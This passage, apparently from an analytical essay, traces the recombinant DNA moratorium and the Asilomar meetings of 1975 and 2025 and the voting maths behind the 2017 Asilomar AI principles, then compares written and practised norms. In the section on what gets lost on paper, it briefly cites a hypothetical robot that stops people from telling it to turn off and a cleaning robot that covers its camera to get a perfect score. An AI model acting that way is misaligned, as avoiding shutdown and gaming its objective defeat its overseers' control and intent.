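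The fullest account is by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), he traces the trouble to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. Berg postponed the experiment.

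Two years later Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

Berg's committee published its answer in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In the letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, eleven scientists asked colleagues throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

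- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they didn't already have
- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

They also asked colleagues to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to postpone or even abandon worthwhile experiments.

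Some of the signatures resulted from bargaining. By one account that Fredrickson cites, Cohen worried that a committee without plasmid experts would single out his field, and he threatened to write his own letter. Berg then asked him to sign the committee's letter.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalled that many scientists were dismayed but the moratorium was "universally observed". An official history, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, uses the same two words, so it may not be independent evidence. But Fredrickson's long account also mentions no breach, and it describes people actively complying. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pledged to stop experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memo on the risks. The French research agency applied the moratorium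 when it reviewed grants that summer.

The pause was also fairly easy to keep. It covered two types of experiment and lasted seven months. According to Cernea Clark's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025), only a handful of laboratories in the world could do this kind of research at the time.

### The divided meeting of 1975

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned them at the start that if they couldn't reach a consensus, they had nobody else to turn to.

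On the second day a panel proposed an elaborate system for classifying experiments with plasmids. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, was very worried that its recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wanted to end the moratorium without restrictions like these. He had signed the 1974 letter, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. When Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which panel members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted that they probably all had too little.

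Others wanted more caution. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, wrote a one-man minority report asking colleagues to hold off on experiments with animal viruses until they had DNA carriers that were safe in theory. A day later his panel amended its report to support such biological safeguards as well as secure laboratories.

That evening a group of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability. One suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

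The organisers spent the night writing a statement. In the morning Berg hoped to gauge opinion without formal votes, but Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, suggested testing the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Almost everyone raised a hand. A definite proposal can show a group how much it agrees on, which these participants had not found out in three days of argument.

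The details were harder to agree on. People repeatedly tried to change the definitions of hazard, and one protested that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's work. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called a vote on the whole statement. One observer counted about four hands against it, and Fredrickson names five opponents: Lederberg, Watson, Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Cohen said he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording.

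People were less convinced than the margin suggests. Anderson, who remained one of the meeting's harshest critics, voted in favour. He later explained that he couldn't be completely negative because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues.

### From the statement to the guidelines

The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matched each level with precautions. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear lab coats and could not eat in the laboratory. At the highest, they needed air locks and had to shower before leaving. The organisers advised against a few experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

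The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the meeting's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. Full guidelines followed in June 1976 and added a scale for how well the bacteria themselves could survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, researchers had to use weakened strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive.

The guidelines weren't law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its money. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the field, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson had insisted on guidelines partly because the NIH could revise them more easily than regulations. The agency revised them in January 1979, easing the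 requirements for work with *E. coli* after these experiments had caused no harm.

In 2004 Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Watson had therefore been right about the danger, but he couldn't have shown this in 1975. Fredrickson argued that it would be unfair to judge the meeting by what people learned later. A fairer criticism is that it took nearly four years to relax the rules substantially.

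### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary. They discussed biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and the public's role in all of this. Cobb, who took part, wrote that no single issue dominated as one had in 1975, and that the participants couldn't even produce one position document for each theme.

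Instead, participants spent about three months drafting and revising separate statements. They called these "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail. The organisers published any entreaty that at least 10% of the attendees endorsed, 27 in all. In one, the signers condemn biological weapons. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the signers of another suggest restricting access to the data behind biological AI models according to risk. The two entreaties on using biotechnology in conservation mostly set out the arguments on each side.

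The AI conference of 2017 had required 90% support. With a 10% threshold, organisers can publish many more specific proposals, and opposing groups can each have their own. But readers can't assume that most participants agreed with an entreaty. Cobb saw the entreaties as beginnings rather than conclusions. This seems right, but it also means the 2025 meeting didn't settle anything in the way the 1975 vote had.

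### What can go wrong with early rules

The DNA rules were too strict because they rested on guesses. One working group put every "shotgun" experiment, in which researchers clone random pieces of an organism's DNA, in its highest hazard class. This dismayed scientists who would have needed high-security laboratories, which were scarce. Even small wording mistakes could cause trouble. When *Nature* reprinted the 1974 letter, it dropped a word, which made the letter seem to ban research that Anderson had been doing for years.

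An early list can also miss things. Schneider thought the Asilomar AI principles should have covered machine consciousness, since people might be able to harm a conscious AI.

Lederberg's fear that rules would harden came only partly true. Congress never turned the guidelines into law, and the NIH relaxed them. But they lasted longer than the worries that had produced them. When Fredrickson wrote in 1991, the committee was only beginning to consider changing its 1976 definition of recombinant DNA.

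A harder objection to answer is that early rules settle questions before the people affected have had a say. In 1975 the activist group Science for the People sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists couldn't wisely regulate this work alone, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had more say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Baltimore had excluded genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technology from discussion at the start. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), the organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but didn't.

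Berg's defence was that these problems were still far off, while the experiments were about to happen. That was a reasonable way to run a three-day meeting, but by the time the other questions became urgent, the scientists had already established safety as the main issue and themselves as the people to handle it. *Taking responsibility*, an article written for the anniversary, argues that this kind of self-regulation won public acquiescence in the short run but eventually bred distrust. The 2025 meeting invited a much wider range of people, but campaigners still disputed its legitimacy. An open statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) opposed letting scientists regulate themselves.

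### Keeping a text open to change

The usual reply to these objections is to make early rules provisional. The organisers of the 1975 meeting did this well. They described their risk levels as "interim assignments" that scientists would need to revise up or down, and proposed annual workshops to reassess them. The NIH guidelines also included a procedure for amendments.

More importantly, the NIH committee had the job of using it. The committee had met 42 times by February 1990, and it didn't need to ask everyone who had voted at Asilomar before changing a rule. From 1978 it also had lay members. Fredrickson had doubts about them at first but later thought they had helped calm the political dispute.

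Another option is to acknowledge the disagreement in the text, as the Capability Caution principle does by beginning "There being no consensus". Selman took the principle to mean that researchers should assume neither that AI will become superhuman nor that it can't. New evidence is unlikely to prove such a principle wrong, because it stops applying if a consensus forms. But it rules out very little, and nobody is responsible for deciding when a consensus exists.

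The Asilomar AI list seems never to have been revised. The AI researcher Toby Walsh called it "a work in progress" in 2017, but it still has 23 principles, and those that Conn quoted in her interviews that year match the current wording almost exactly. The only substantive difference is in the interview with Schneider, where AI designers have an "obligation and responsibility" to shape the moral implications of their systems. The published wording is weaker: "a responsibility and opportunity". The stronger phrase is probably left over from a draft.

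Signatures may be part of the reason the Future of Life Institute has left its old list of principles unchanged. Changing a principle now would attribute new words to thousands of people who hadn't agreed to them, including some who have since died. The institute could avoid this by numbering the versions and recording which one each person signed, or by letting signatures lapse after a set date unless people renew them. Instead, the stricter *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of 2026 got its own signers.

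### Does the DNA case carry over to AI?

Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach would work as well for newer controversies, because they involved more economic self-interest and deeper conflicts of values. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* similarly contrasts the university scientists of the 1970s with today's AI developers, most of whom work for private companies.

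The contrast is real, but money was already involved in the DNA case. Cohen gave Stanford a description of the invention on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter he and Boyer signed was published. Stanford applied for a patent that November, during the moratorium. Berg knew by the time of the meeting, but few others did. Cobb thinks that if the news had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

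In Greene's terms, the veil had already started to lift for two of the eleven signers. They signed anyway, but they gave up little, because the pause stopped certain experiments for a few months and didn't prevent them from owning the technique.

The rules came under more strain once researchers had aommercial reason to work quickly. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and several groups were soon competing to clone the gene for insulin. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes in a plasmid that the NIH hadn't yet certified. According to Yi, Ullrich had mistakenly thought it was approved. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. An observer of Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic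 not to know the NIH rules".

The guidelines restricted work with natural animal genes, which might carry unknown hazards, so Genentech legally avoided the restriction by having chemists build an artificial insulin gene. The rules arguably served their purpose, since they gave the company a reason to choose a method with fewer unknowns. An AI rule could work the same way if developers had a safer route to roughly the same product.

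A pause in AI would be much harder to keep than the one in 1974. Some of the eleven scientists who called for that pause had to give up their own experiments, and few laboratories outside their circle could have overtaken them. The 2023 letter to AI labs asked for a pause of about the same length, but most of its signers had no large training run to stop, and the companies that had one would have been holding back their main product.

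Once a model is public, agreement among its developers may not be enough to keep a safeguard in place. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

AI developers also don't depend on a single cautious funder the way most DNA researchers depended on the NIH. In 1975 the scientists had good reason to expect the government to step in if they failed to agree. Cobb believes they accepted restrictions because they feared that federal rules would be harsher. The leaders of American AI companies had much less reason to fear such rules in September 2026, when the president rejected their request for a slowdown.

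## Does it matter if everyone endorses only part of a list?

In 1975 Berg asked the scientists at Asilomar to vote on their statement as a whole. The organisers of the 2017 AI conference measured support for each principle separately and kept those that at least 90% of participants backed. This ensured strong support for each principle, but not necessarily for the whole list.

### Ninety per cent of what?

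It is easy to confuse three facts about a list like this:

- each principle has the support of at least 90% of the voters
- most voters accept the whole list
- every voter accepts certain principles on it, which make up the unanimous subset

The 2017 survey established only that each principle had at least 90% support. The Future of Life Institute's account of the meeting gives this threshold but no count for any single principle, so most of the principles could have had unanimous support, or none of them.

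Suppose 100 people vote on 23 principles and exactly ten of them reject each one. That makes 230 rejections, or 2.3 per person on average. The number of people who accept the whole list depends on how those rejections are spread:

| Who rejects each principle | People who accept all 23 |
| --- | --- |
| The same ten people every time | 90 |
| Ten people at random, drawn afresh for each principle | About 9 |
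| Ten new people each time until everyone has rejected something | 0 |

The middle figure is 0.9 to the power of 23, which is about 0.089. The unanimous subset is empty in all three cases because each principle is rejected by at least one person.

The real share at Asilomar was probably well above 9%, because some principles presumably had more than the minimum support and objections tend to cluster. For example, someone who thought superintelligence was a distraction might have rejected several of the five longer-term principles and nothing else.

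Even with a much higher approval threshold, many people could still reject part of the list. If only one person in 100 rejects each principle, up to 23 people may reject at least one. To guarantee that a majority accepted all 23, the organisers would have had to allow no more than two rejections per 100 voters on each principle. Shortening the list also helps. If five principles each have 90% support, at least half of the voters accept all five.

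### Can a popular list contradict itself?

If nobody accepts the whole list, its principles might not even fit together. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, worked out when this can happen. They studied groups that vote on each statement separately and accept it if enough members do. In their example, a three-member government decides whether to act against country X, which may have weapons of mass destruction:

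| | X has the weapons | We should act if and only if X has them | We should act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. The government concludes that X has no such weapons, that it should act only if X has them, and that it should act.

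The threshold needed to prevent this depends on how many statements it can take to produce a contradiction. Dietrich and List look for sets of statements that contradict one another but stop doing so if anyone removes a single statement. Let *z* be the size of the largest such set, *n* the number of voters and *m* the number of votes a statement needs. The accepted statements are certain to be consistent only if

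*m* > *n* − *n*/*z*

For the three-member government, *z* is 3, so *m* has to be more than 2 and only unanimity is safe.

With 100 voters and a threshold of 90, the condition holds as long as *z* is nine or less. Each accepted principle has at most ten opponents, so nine principles have at most 90 opponents in total, and at least ten voters accept all nine. If those voters' views are consistent, the nine principles must be consistent too.

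Even if each of ten principles has 90% support, everyone could oppose one of them. Suppose a research fund has nine proposed projects and enough money for eight. A hundred people vote on whether to fund each project and whether to stay within the budget. A different ten people oppose each project, and the remaining ten want to fund all nine and overspend. All ten proposals get 90 votes, but nobody could carry them all out.

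The result covers statements about what people should do as well as statements of fact, so it applies to principles. Contradictions that need ten or more statements are probably rare, and most of the Asilomar principles are too loosely worded to contradict one another logically. A 90% threshold therefore protects well against contradiction.

Requiring 90% approval for each principle can still leave gaps in a list. Suppose 90 of 100 voters agree that outsiders should test any dangerous model, and 90 agree that a certain kind of model is dangerous. If no one objects to both, perhaps only 80 voters accept that outsiders should test models of that kind. The list would then include both premises but not the conclusion. A critic who derives a demand from the listed principles therefore can't assume that 90% of the voters would support it.

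When statements are linked in this way, only a unanimity rule guarantees that a list will include everything that follows from the statements on it. The drawback, as Dietrich and List note, is that the group takes no position on many questions.

Organisers could also vote on statements in order and let earlier decisions settle later ones. This prevents contradictions, but the outcome can depend on the order. If the government votes first on whether X has the weapons and then on the rule, it must decide against action. If it votes first on whether to act and then on the rule, it must act and conclude that X has the weapons, which two of its three members deny.

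### Signing with reservations

Survey participants could judge each principle separately, but signatories had to endorse the finished list as a whole, and some did so with clear reservations.

Yoshua Bengio told Conn (2017, *Yoshua Bengio Interview*) that he thought it important "to send a message", even though he didn't agree with all the wordings. He felt that the media and decision-makers didn't represent his colleagues' understanding of the issues. Under the value alignment principle, designers should build highly autonomous AI so that its goals can be "assured" to align with human values. Bengio thought "assured" was perhaps too strong, because perfect alignment might be impossible, and suggested something like "we'll do our best". That would weaken the principle a lot, since a designer could do their best and still build a misaligned system.

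He also had doubts about requiring AI systems to explain their decisions. He agreed that complex systems shouldn't become a tool for abusing people who can't find out how they work. But he feared that a strict rule could bar machine learning from publicly used systems.

Dan Weld said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he was "a little bit torn" about signing, partly because the wording of many principles worried him. He was uneasy about the principle on AI's future capabilities and the one on catastrophic and existential risks, which asks for planning in proportion to their expected impact. "How could I disagree?" he said of the second. But he thought it implied that AI had a significant chance of posing an existential risk, and he didn't believe people should spend much time worrying about that. He also found the list unsatisfying because it set no priorities, and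 he pointed out that many of the principles would apply equally well to biotechnology or pesticides. He signed because he thought the spirit of the list was right.

Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety, refused to sign the Asilomar AI Principles because of what they left out about transparency. Two of the principles cover transparency, one for AI that causes harm and one for AI in court decisions. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) calls these helpful but much too narrow. Hibbard wanted developers to tell everyone what each advanced AI system is for and how it works, because the public would otherwise have to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague principles reasonably. He wrote that signing "indicates acceptance of this omission".

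Agreeing with the principles was therefore quite different from signing the list. Bengio signed even though he wanted to reword at least one principle, while Hibbard refused even though he rejected none of the 23 outright. Separate votes on each principle could have recorded objections to wording, such as Bengio's, but not Hibbard's complaint, which was about something not on the list. They would probably also have missed Weld's unease about the principle on catastrophic risks, because he was happy to endorse it and disliked only what he thought it implied.

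### The case for a unanimous subset

When a principle gets 90% support in a secret vote, any participant can later say they opposed it, which they couldn't do if everyone had accepted it. Participants who all accepted a principle can still claim that they changed their minds or meant something else by it, but those are weaker excuses.

Rawls (1987) gives another reason to look for common ground. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, he argued that citizens of a free society will never all share one religion or moral theory, but can reach the same principles of justice from different starting points. In his example, some people support basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, others because they follow the liberalism of Kant or Mill, and others because they think political values such as liberty and fairness are reason enough.

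Rawls contrasted this kind of agreement with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while the balance of power does. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, a group keeps supporting the principles after it gains power.

This is a useful test for AI principles. In the earlier example of four labs, a lab that wanted to share the benefits of AI only until it expected to win would have agreed to a truce. But a vote doesn't record people's reasons, so it can't show which kind of agreement they have reached. Everyone might accept one principle out of caution, while 90% might accept another out of conviction. Rawls thought a stable democracy needed the support of a substantial majority of its politically active citizens, not all of them.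 His argument gives good support for leaving people's deeper reasons out of a text, but weaker support for demanding unanimity.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) described incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on one level of a question and leave other levels open. He was particularly interested in agreement about specific cases. For example, people may want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, to keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure species might provide a medicine. They can support the same law without settling which reason is right. Judges often reach such agreements because they have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues who disagree with them about fundamentals.

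People can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein wrote that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. People who weren't part of the agreement must then do much of the important work of deciding what the principle requires. Most AI principles are like this. Everyone at a conference can agree that AI should benefit as many people as possible, but a company or a court will still have to decide what that means for a particular product.

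Rawls called agreement on a conception of justice "worthless" unless people also agree on how to weigh evidence and how to tell whether anyone has met its requirements.

Sunstein's work suggests looking for unanimity on specific practices. Researchers who disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity might all accept that a company should fix a known security flaw before it releases a model. But at the 1975 meeting, almost everyone raised a hand for Brenner's general sentence about "appropriate safeguards", and the arguments were about the details. Unlike judges, who have to decide the case in front of them, people at a conference can put off a hard detail.

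General agreements are also useful. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein writes that agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech is crucial to making a constitution, while agreement on particular practices is crucial to living under one. By that comparison, a list like the Asilomar principles gives a field only the first kind of agreement.

### What unanimity costs

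Unanimity is hard to reach in a large group. Suppose each of 100 voters has a 1% chance of rejecting a good principle, perhaps because they misread it or dislike one word. The principle then has a 37% chance of unanimous support, and on average about eight of 23 such principles would receive it. With 1,000 voters, probably none would.

A determined objector can do more damage than a careless one. Governments that negotiate by consensus accept this risk, and they sometimes fail to reach an agreement. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), this year's review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, held every five years, ended without consensus on an outcome document.

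Drafters who need everybody's support also have a reason to remove anything somebody might dispute. Weld's "How could I disagree?" is a warning sign, because readers learn almost nothing about the people who accept a principle that no reasonable person could reject. Weld had a similar complaint about the principle that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. He fervently hoped they would, but he couldn't see what force the principle had. He said that it takes two to race, and that each side could blame the other while making its own weapons more accurate.

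The most serious drawback of publishing only the principles everyone endorses is that this leaves out the questions that matter most. Suppose all the researchers at a meeting agree that AI should benefit humanity, but they split 70 to 30 on whether companies should stop training larger models. The published list would contain only the statement about benefits. A government deciding what to do about larger models would learn much more from the 70–30 split.

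Organisers can avoid most of these drawbacks by publishing the full list with the level of support for each item and marking the items that everyone accepted. The 2017 organisers had already surveyed all the participants, so this would have taken little extra work.

### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, makes decisions by "rough consensus", which requires neither unanimity nor a fixed percentage. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains why. Full consensus would let one stubborn person stop everything by repeating "No!", and a majority vote would let the group ignore a minority that had found a real flaw. So the chair of a working group is meant to look at the objections themselves. Once the group has properly considered an objection, it can change the proposal or explain why the objection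 isn't serious enough to stop it. The objector may still be unhappy, but can appeal.

The chair's wording affects who objects. If the chair asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?", people who would merely prefer something else may complain. Asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" makes it more likely that only people who think it wouldn't work will object. Bengio could evidently live with the word "assured", but Hibbard couldn't accept a list that left out broader transparency.

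Resnick argues that head counts can mislead in both directions. In one of his examples, 100 people support a new protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, the group has no consensus. In another, a handful of experts have answered a colleague's objection, and the colleague recruits 100 people, mostly from the same company, to repeat it. If the newcomers have no further arguments, the chair can still declare rough consensus. Resnick rejects the idea that percentages can determine consensus, although an earlier IETF document described 51% as too little for rough consensus and 99% as more than enough.

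He also warns against two kinds of false agreement. In one, objectors give up because they are tired of arguing. In the other, two people drop their objections to each other's proposals, and the group adopts both without fixing the problems in either.

By this standard, a 90% vote isn't enough. The Asilomar groups reworded principles in response to criticism, but the organisers' account of the meeting doesn't list the objections that remained or any replies to them. Readers can't tell whether a principle's opponents had a good argument, and thousands of signatures collected afterwards don't help them find out.

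But the method suits engineering better than ethics. Engineers can test whether a protocol congests a network, but no test can settle how widely the wealth from AI should be shared, so a chair who ruled that the group had answered an objection on that subject would have a lot of power. Even the IETF finds the method difficult, and Resnick wrote partly because the IETF's decisions increasingly looked like votes. The easiest practice for a conference to copy would be publishing each serious objection alongside the group's reply.

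### Three ways to collect signatures

Organisers can ask people to sign a whole package, to endorse items one by one, or to sign a single sentence.

| Design | Example | What a signature tells readers | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole package | Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | The signer thought the list was worth supporting overall | It hides objections to single principles |
| Item by item | The biotechnology entreaties, 2025 | Which statements the signer accepts | Signers can skip the demanding ones |
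| One sentence | Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | The signer accepts that sentence | It leaves out nearly all the detail |

Putting several principles in one list makes bargains possible. A company might accept strict safety rules only if its rivals also promise to share their safety research, and one list can include both. Such trades are a normal part of making agreements, though Resnick is right that they make for bad engineering. They also leave readers unable to tell which principles signers cared about and which they accepted only to get the others.

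Item-by-item endorsement is more honest, and it gives people less reason to vote tactically. Dietrich and List showed that when a group decides each statement separately by a fixed quota, no voter can move the result on any statement towards their own view by misreporting that view. Readers can also learn from what a signer leaves out. If the head of an AI lab endorsed 22 principles but not Race Avoidance, people would notice. But 23 yes-or-no choices allow more than eight million combinations, so most readers would look only at the totals. Item-by-item endorsement also doesn't help someone like Hibbard unless signers can propose additions.

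The 2023 statement on extinction risk is a single sentence written to win broad support. The Center for AI Safety wanted it to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took AI's most severe risks seriously. The signatories would probably have struggled to agree on 23 principles, since they include the heads of AI labs, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, and professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

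A short text can exclude people who would sign a much longer one. Someone with Weld's views in 2017 could sign the whole Asilomar list, but could hardly sign the 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its drafters won broad support by leaving out how likely extinction is, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it. This let people who want to stop the development of advanced AI sign alongside people who are building it.

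The Center mainly wanted to make it easier to talk about the risk, and the signers' names were enough for that. But the statement would be little help to anyone choosing between two laws, because the signers hadn't agreed on how to act on it. Rawls might have called the agreement worthless for that reason, which would be too harsh.

Unanimity among the signatories of a single-sentence statement also means less than it seems to, because everyone who signs accepts the whole sentence. The 90% figure from 2017 at least describes a known group of participants, including those who said no, while an open statement records only its supporters.

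### Principles without a vote

Participants don't have to adopt principles at all. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies held a conference at Asilomar on AI and nuclear and biological weapons. More than 100 experts took part, including people from AI companies and US national laboratories, according to the center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026).

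Ten weeks later the organisers published seven principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) begins with the words "We, the Secretariat, adopt the following principles" and explains that the Secretariat did so "on the basis of deliberations" among the experts. It reports no vote and lists no signatories.

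The result is much firmer than the 2017 list. All seven headings contain the word "must", which appears in only three of the 23 older principles. AI systems must not start or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and AI developers must help anticipate nuclear and biological risks, including by assessing new capabilities before release. One principle sets a test for governments, which should deploy new systems for nuclear command or surveillance only when these "are shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use".

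A secretariat has the advantage that no participant can veto its text. The nuclear treaty conference of the same year needed consensus and produced no agreed document. Officials who couldn't sign a public statement can probably still contribute to the discussion. The secretariat can also revise the principles without going back to thousands of signers. Berke and colleagues call them the first statement of an ongoing process, still open to refinement.

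Readers can't tell whether 95 of the experts supported a given principle or only 40. Because of the name, people who remember the 2017 list may assume that the participants voted on this one too. Anyone who cites the seven principles as the shared view of 100 experts claims more than the secretariat did.

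## How do written norms differ from norms in practice?

Anyone can write down a norm, with or without a vote. Whether people follow it depends largely on what they see their colleagues doing and what they think those colleagues expect of them.

### What people do and what they approve of

The psychologist Robert Cialdini distinguishes descriptive norms (what most people in a group do) from injunctive norms (what most of them approve of). The two can differ. For instance, most people disapprove of littering even in streets full of litter.

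Cialdini (2007), in *Descriptive Social Norms as Underappreciated Sources of Social Control*, commented on a study of compliance with insurance regulations. The researchers found that the regulator's enforcement predicted compliance rather poorly, and they also looked at whether people expected friends and family to disapprove. Cialdini pointed out that informal pressure comes from what others actually do as well as from their disapproval.

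He and his colleagues had seen this at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing fossilised wood. The team left marked pieces along the paths and tested different signs. Visitors took less than 2% of the pieces when a sign just asked them not to take wood, but almost 8% when it lamented that many past visitors had taken some.

A written norm usually shows what people approve of rather than what they do. It can even suggest that they do the opposite. Someone who reads in the Asilomar list that AI developers should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" might well conclude that developers cut corners, since otherwise there would be no need to write it.

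The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built both ideas into her definition of a social norm in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- they believe that enough others follow it
- they believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, and might punish them if they don't

These conditions separate norms from habits and from personal morality. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is a habit, because people do it whether or not anyone expects them to. A scientist who would refuse to invent data even if everyone else did it is following a moral rule. But a scientist who shares code because colleagues do and would think badly of anyone who didn't is following a norm, and will probably stop if the colleagues stop.

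In 2009 Bicchieri and the economist Erte Xiao tested which of the two beliefs matters more. They gave people money and let them decide how much to share with a stranger. They told some of them beforehand what earlier participants had done and what earlier participants thought was right. When the two conflicted, people mostly followed what others had done. People are therefore less likely to follow a written norm when they see others acting against it.

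### What writing adds

Writing a norm down mostly helps people who aren't yet part of the group. Members pick up practised norms by watching colleagues and getting told off, which takes time and depends on who their colleagues are. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn in 2017 that there was no AI community, only "a Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities" of programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists. A roboticist and a statistician may have learned different habits from their supervisors, and a written norm at least gives them the same starting point.

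Written norms also help critics. If an outsider accuses a company of breaking an unwritten rule, the company can reply that it never heard of the rule. When the rule is in a public document, they can argue instead about whether the company broke it. This helps journalists, regulators and junior employees, who lack the standing to declare what the field's unwritten rules are.

This only works if the text is precise enough for someone to identify a breach. A rule that researchers must disclose who paid for a study is precise enough, but many of the Asilomar principles are not.

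### What gets lost on paper

Anca Dragan, a roboticist then at the University of California, Berkeley, signed the Asilomar principles to show support for thinking more carefully about AI's effects on society, but she worried about turning some of them into policy. In Conn (2017), *Anca Dragan Interview*, she compared writing a law to writing a robot's utility function, which scores outcomes so the robot can aim for the highest. Both are difficult because "we can't imagine all the different scenarios" and so can't be sure the words will match what we meant.

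Dragan said that researchers sometimes write down one constraint when they have something more general in mind. Her example was a rule that a robot must always obey when people tell it to turn off. A sufficiently intelligent robot might find a way to stop them from telling it. Similarly, a cleaning robot scored on how little dirt its camera sees can get a perfect score by covering the camera.

The same thing can happen with a rule that requires companies to do 30 days of safety testing before release. A company can spend the 30 days on easy tests, or describe a new model as an update to an old one. A practised norm would be harder to evade this way, because colleagues who know why the testing matters would recognise the trick.

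Dragan's remedy was to make robots uncertain about their objectives, so that they treat what people say and do as evidence of what people want. People already read most rules this way. A nurse who sees a "No running" sign will still run to a cardiac arrest. The comparison with robots fits best when readers have a strong reason to look for loopholes, as a company with a product to launch and a team of lawyers often does.

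Written rules can also leave out the circumstances that made a practice work. In computer security, someone who discovers a flaw in a program usually tells the company responsible before telling the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A code for AI that copied this rule would often be hard to follow because, as the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research groups, points out, it's often unclear whom to tell. Microsoft can fix a flaw in Windows, but if a researcher discovers how to make convincing fake videos, no company can fix the weakness in human eyesight that they exploit.

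A norm in practice can change without anyone formally amending it. The usual rule forbids training models on test questions, for example, but researchers will train on an old test that nobody uses any more. The written Asilomar AI Principles, by contrast, still read almost exactly as they did in 2017.

### Merton's norms and the moon scientists

Science is the best-studied example of the gap between stated and practised norms. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton, worried by the Nazis' control of German science, described four norms that he thought held science together. He inferred them from what scientists wrote about their work and from their indignation when someone broke the rules, rather than from a written code.

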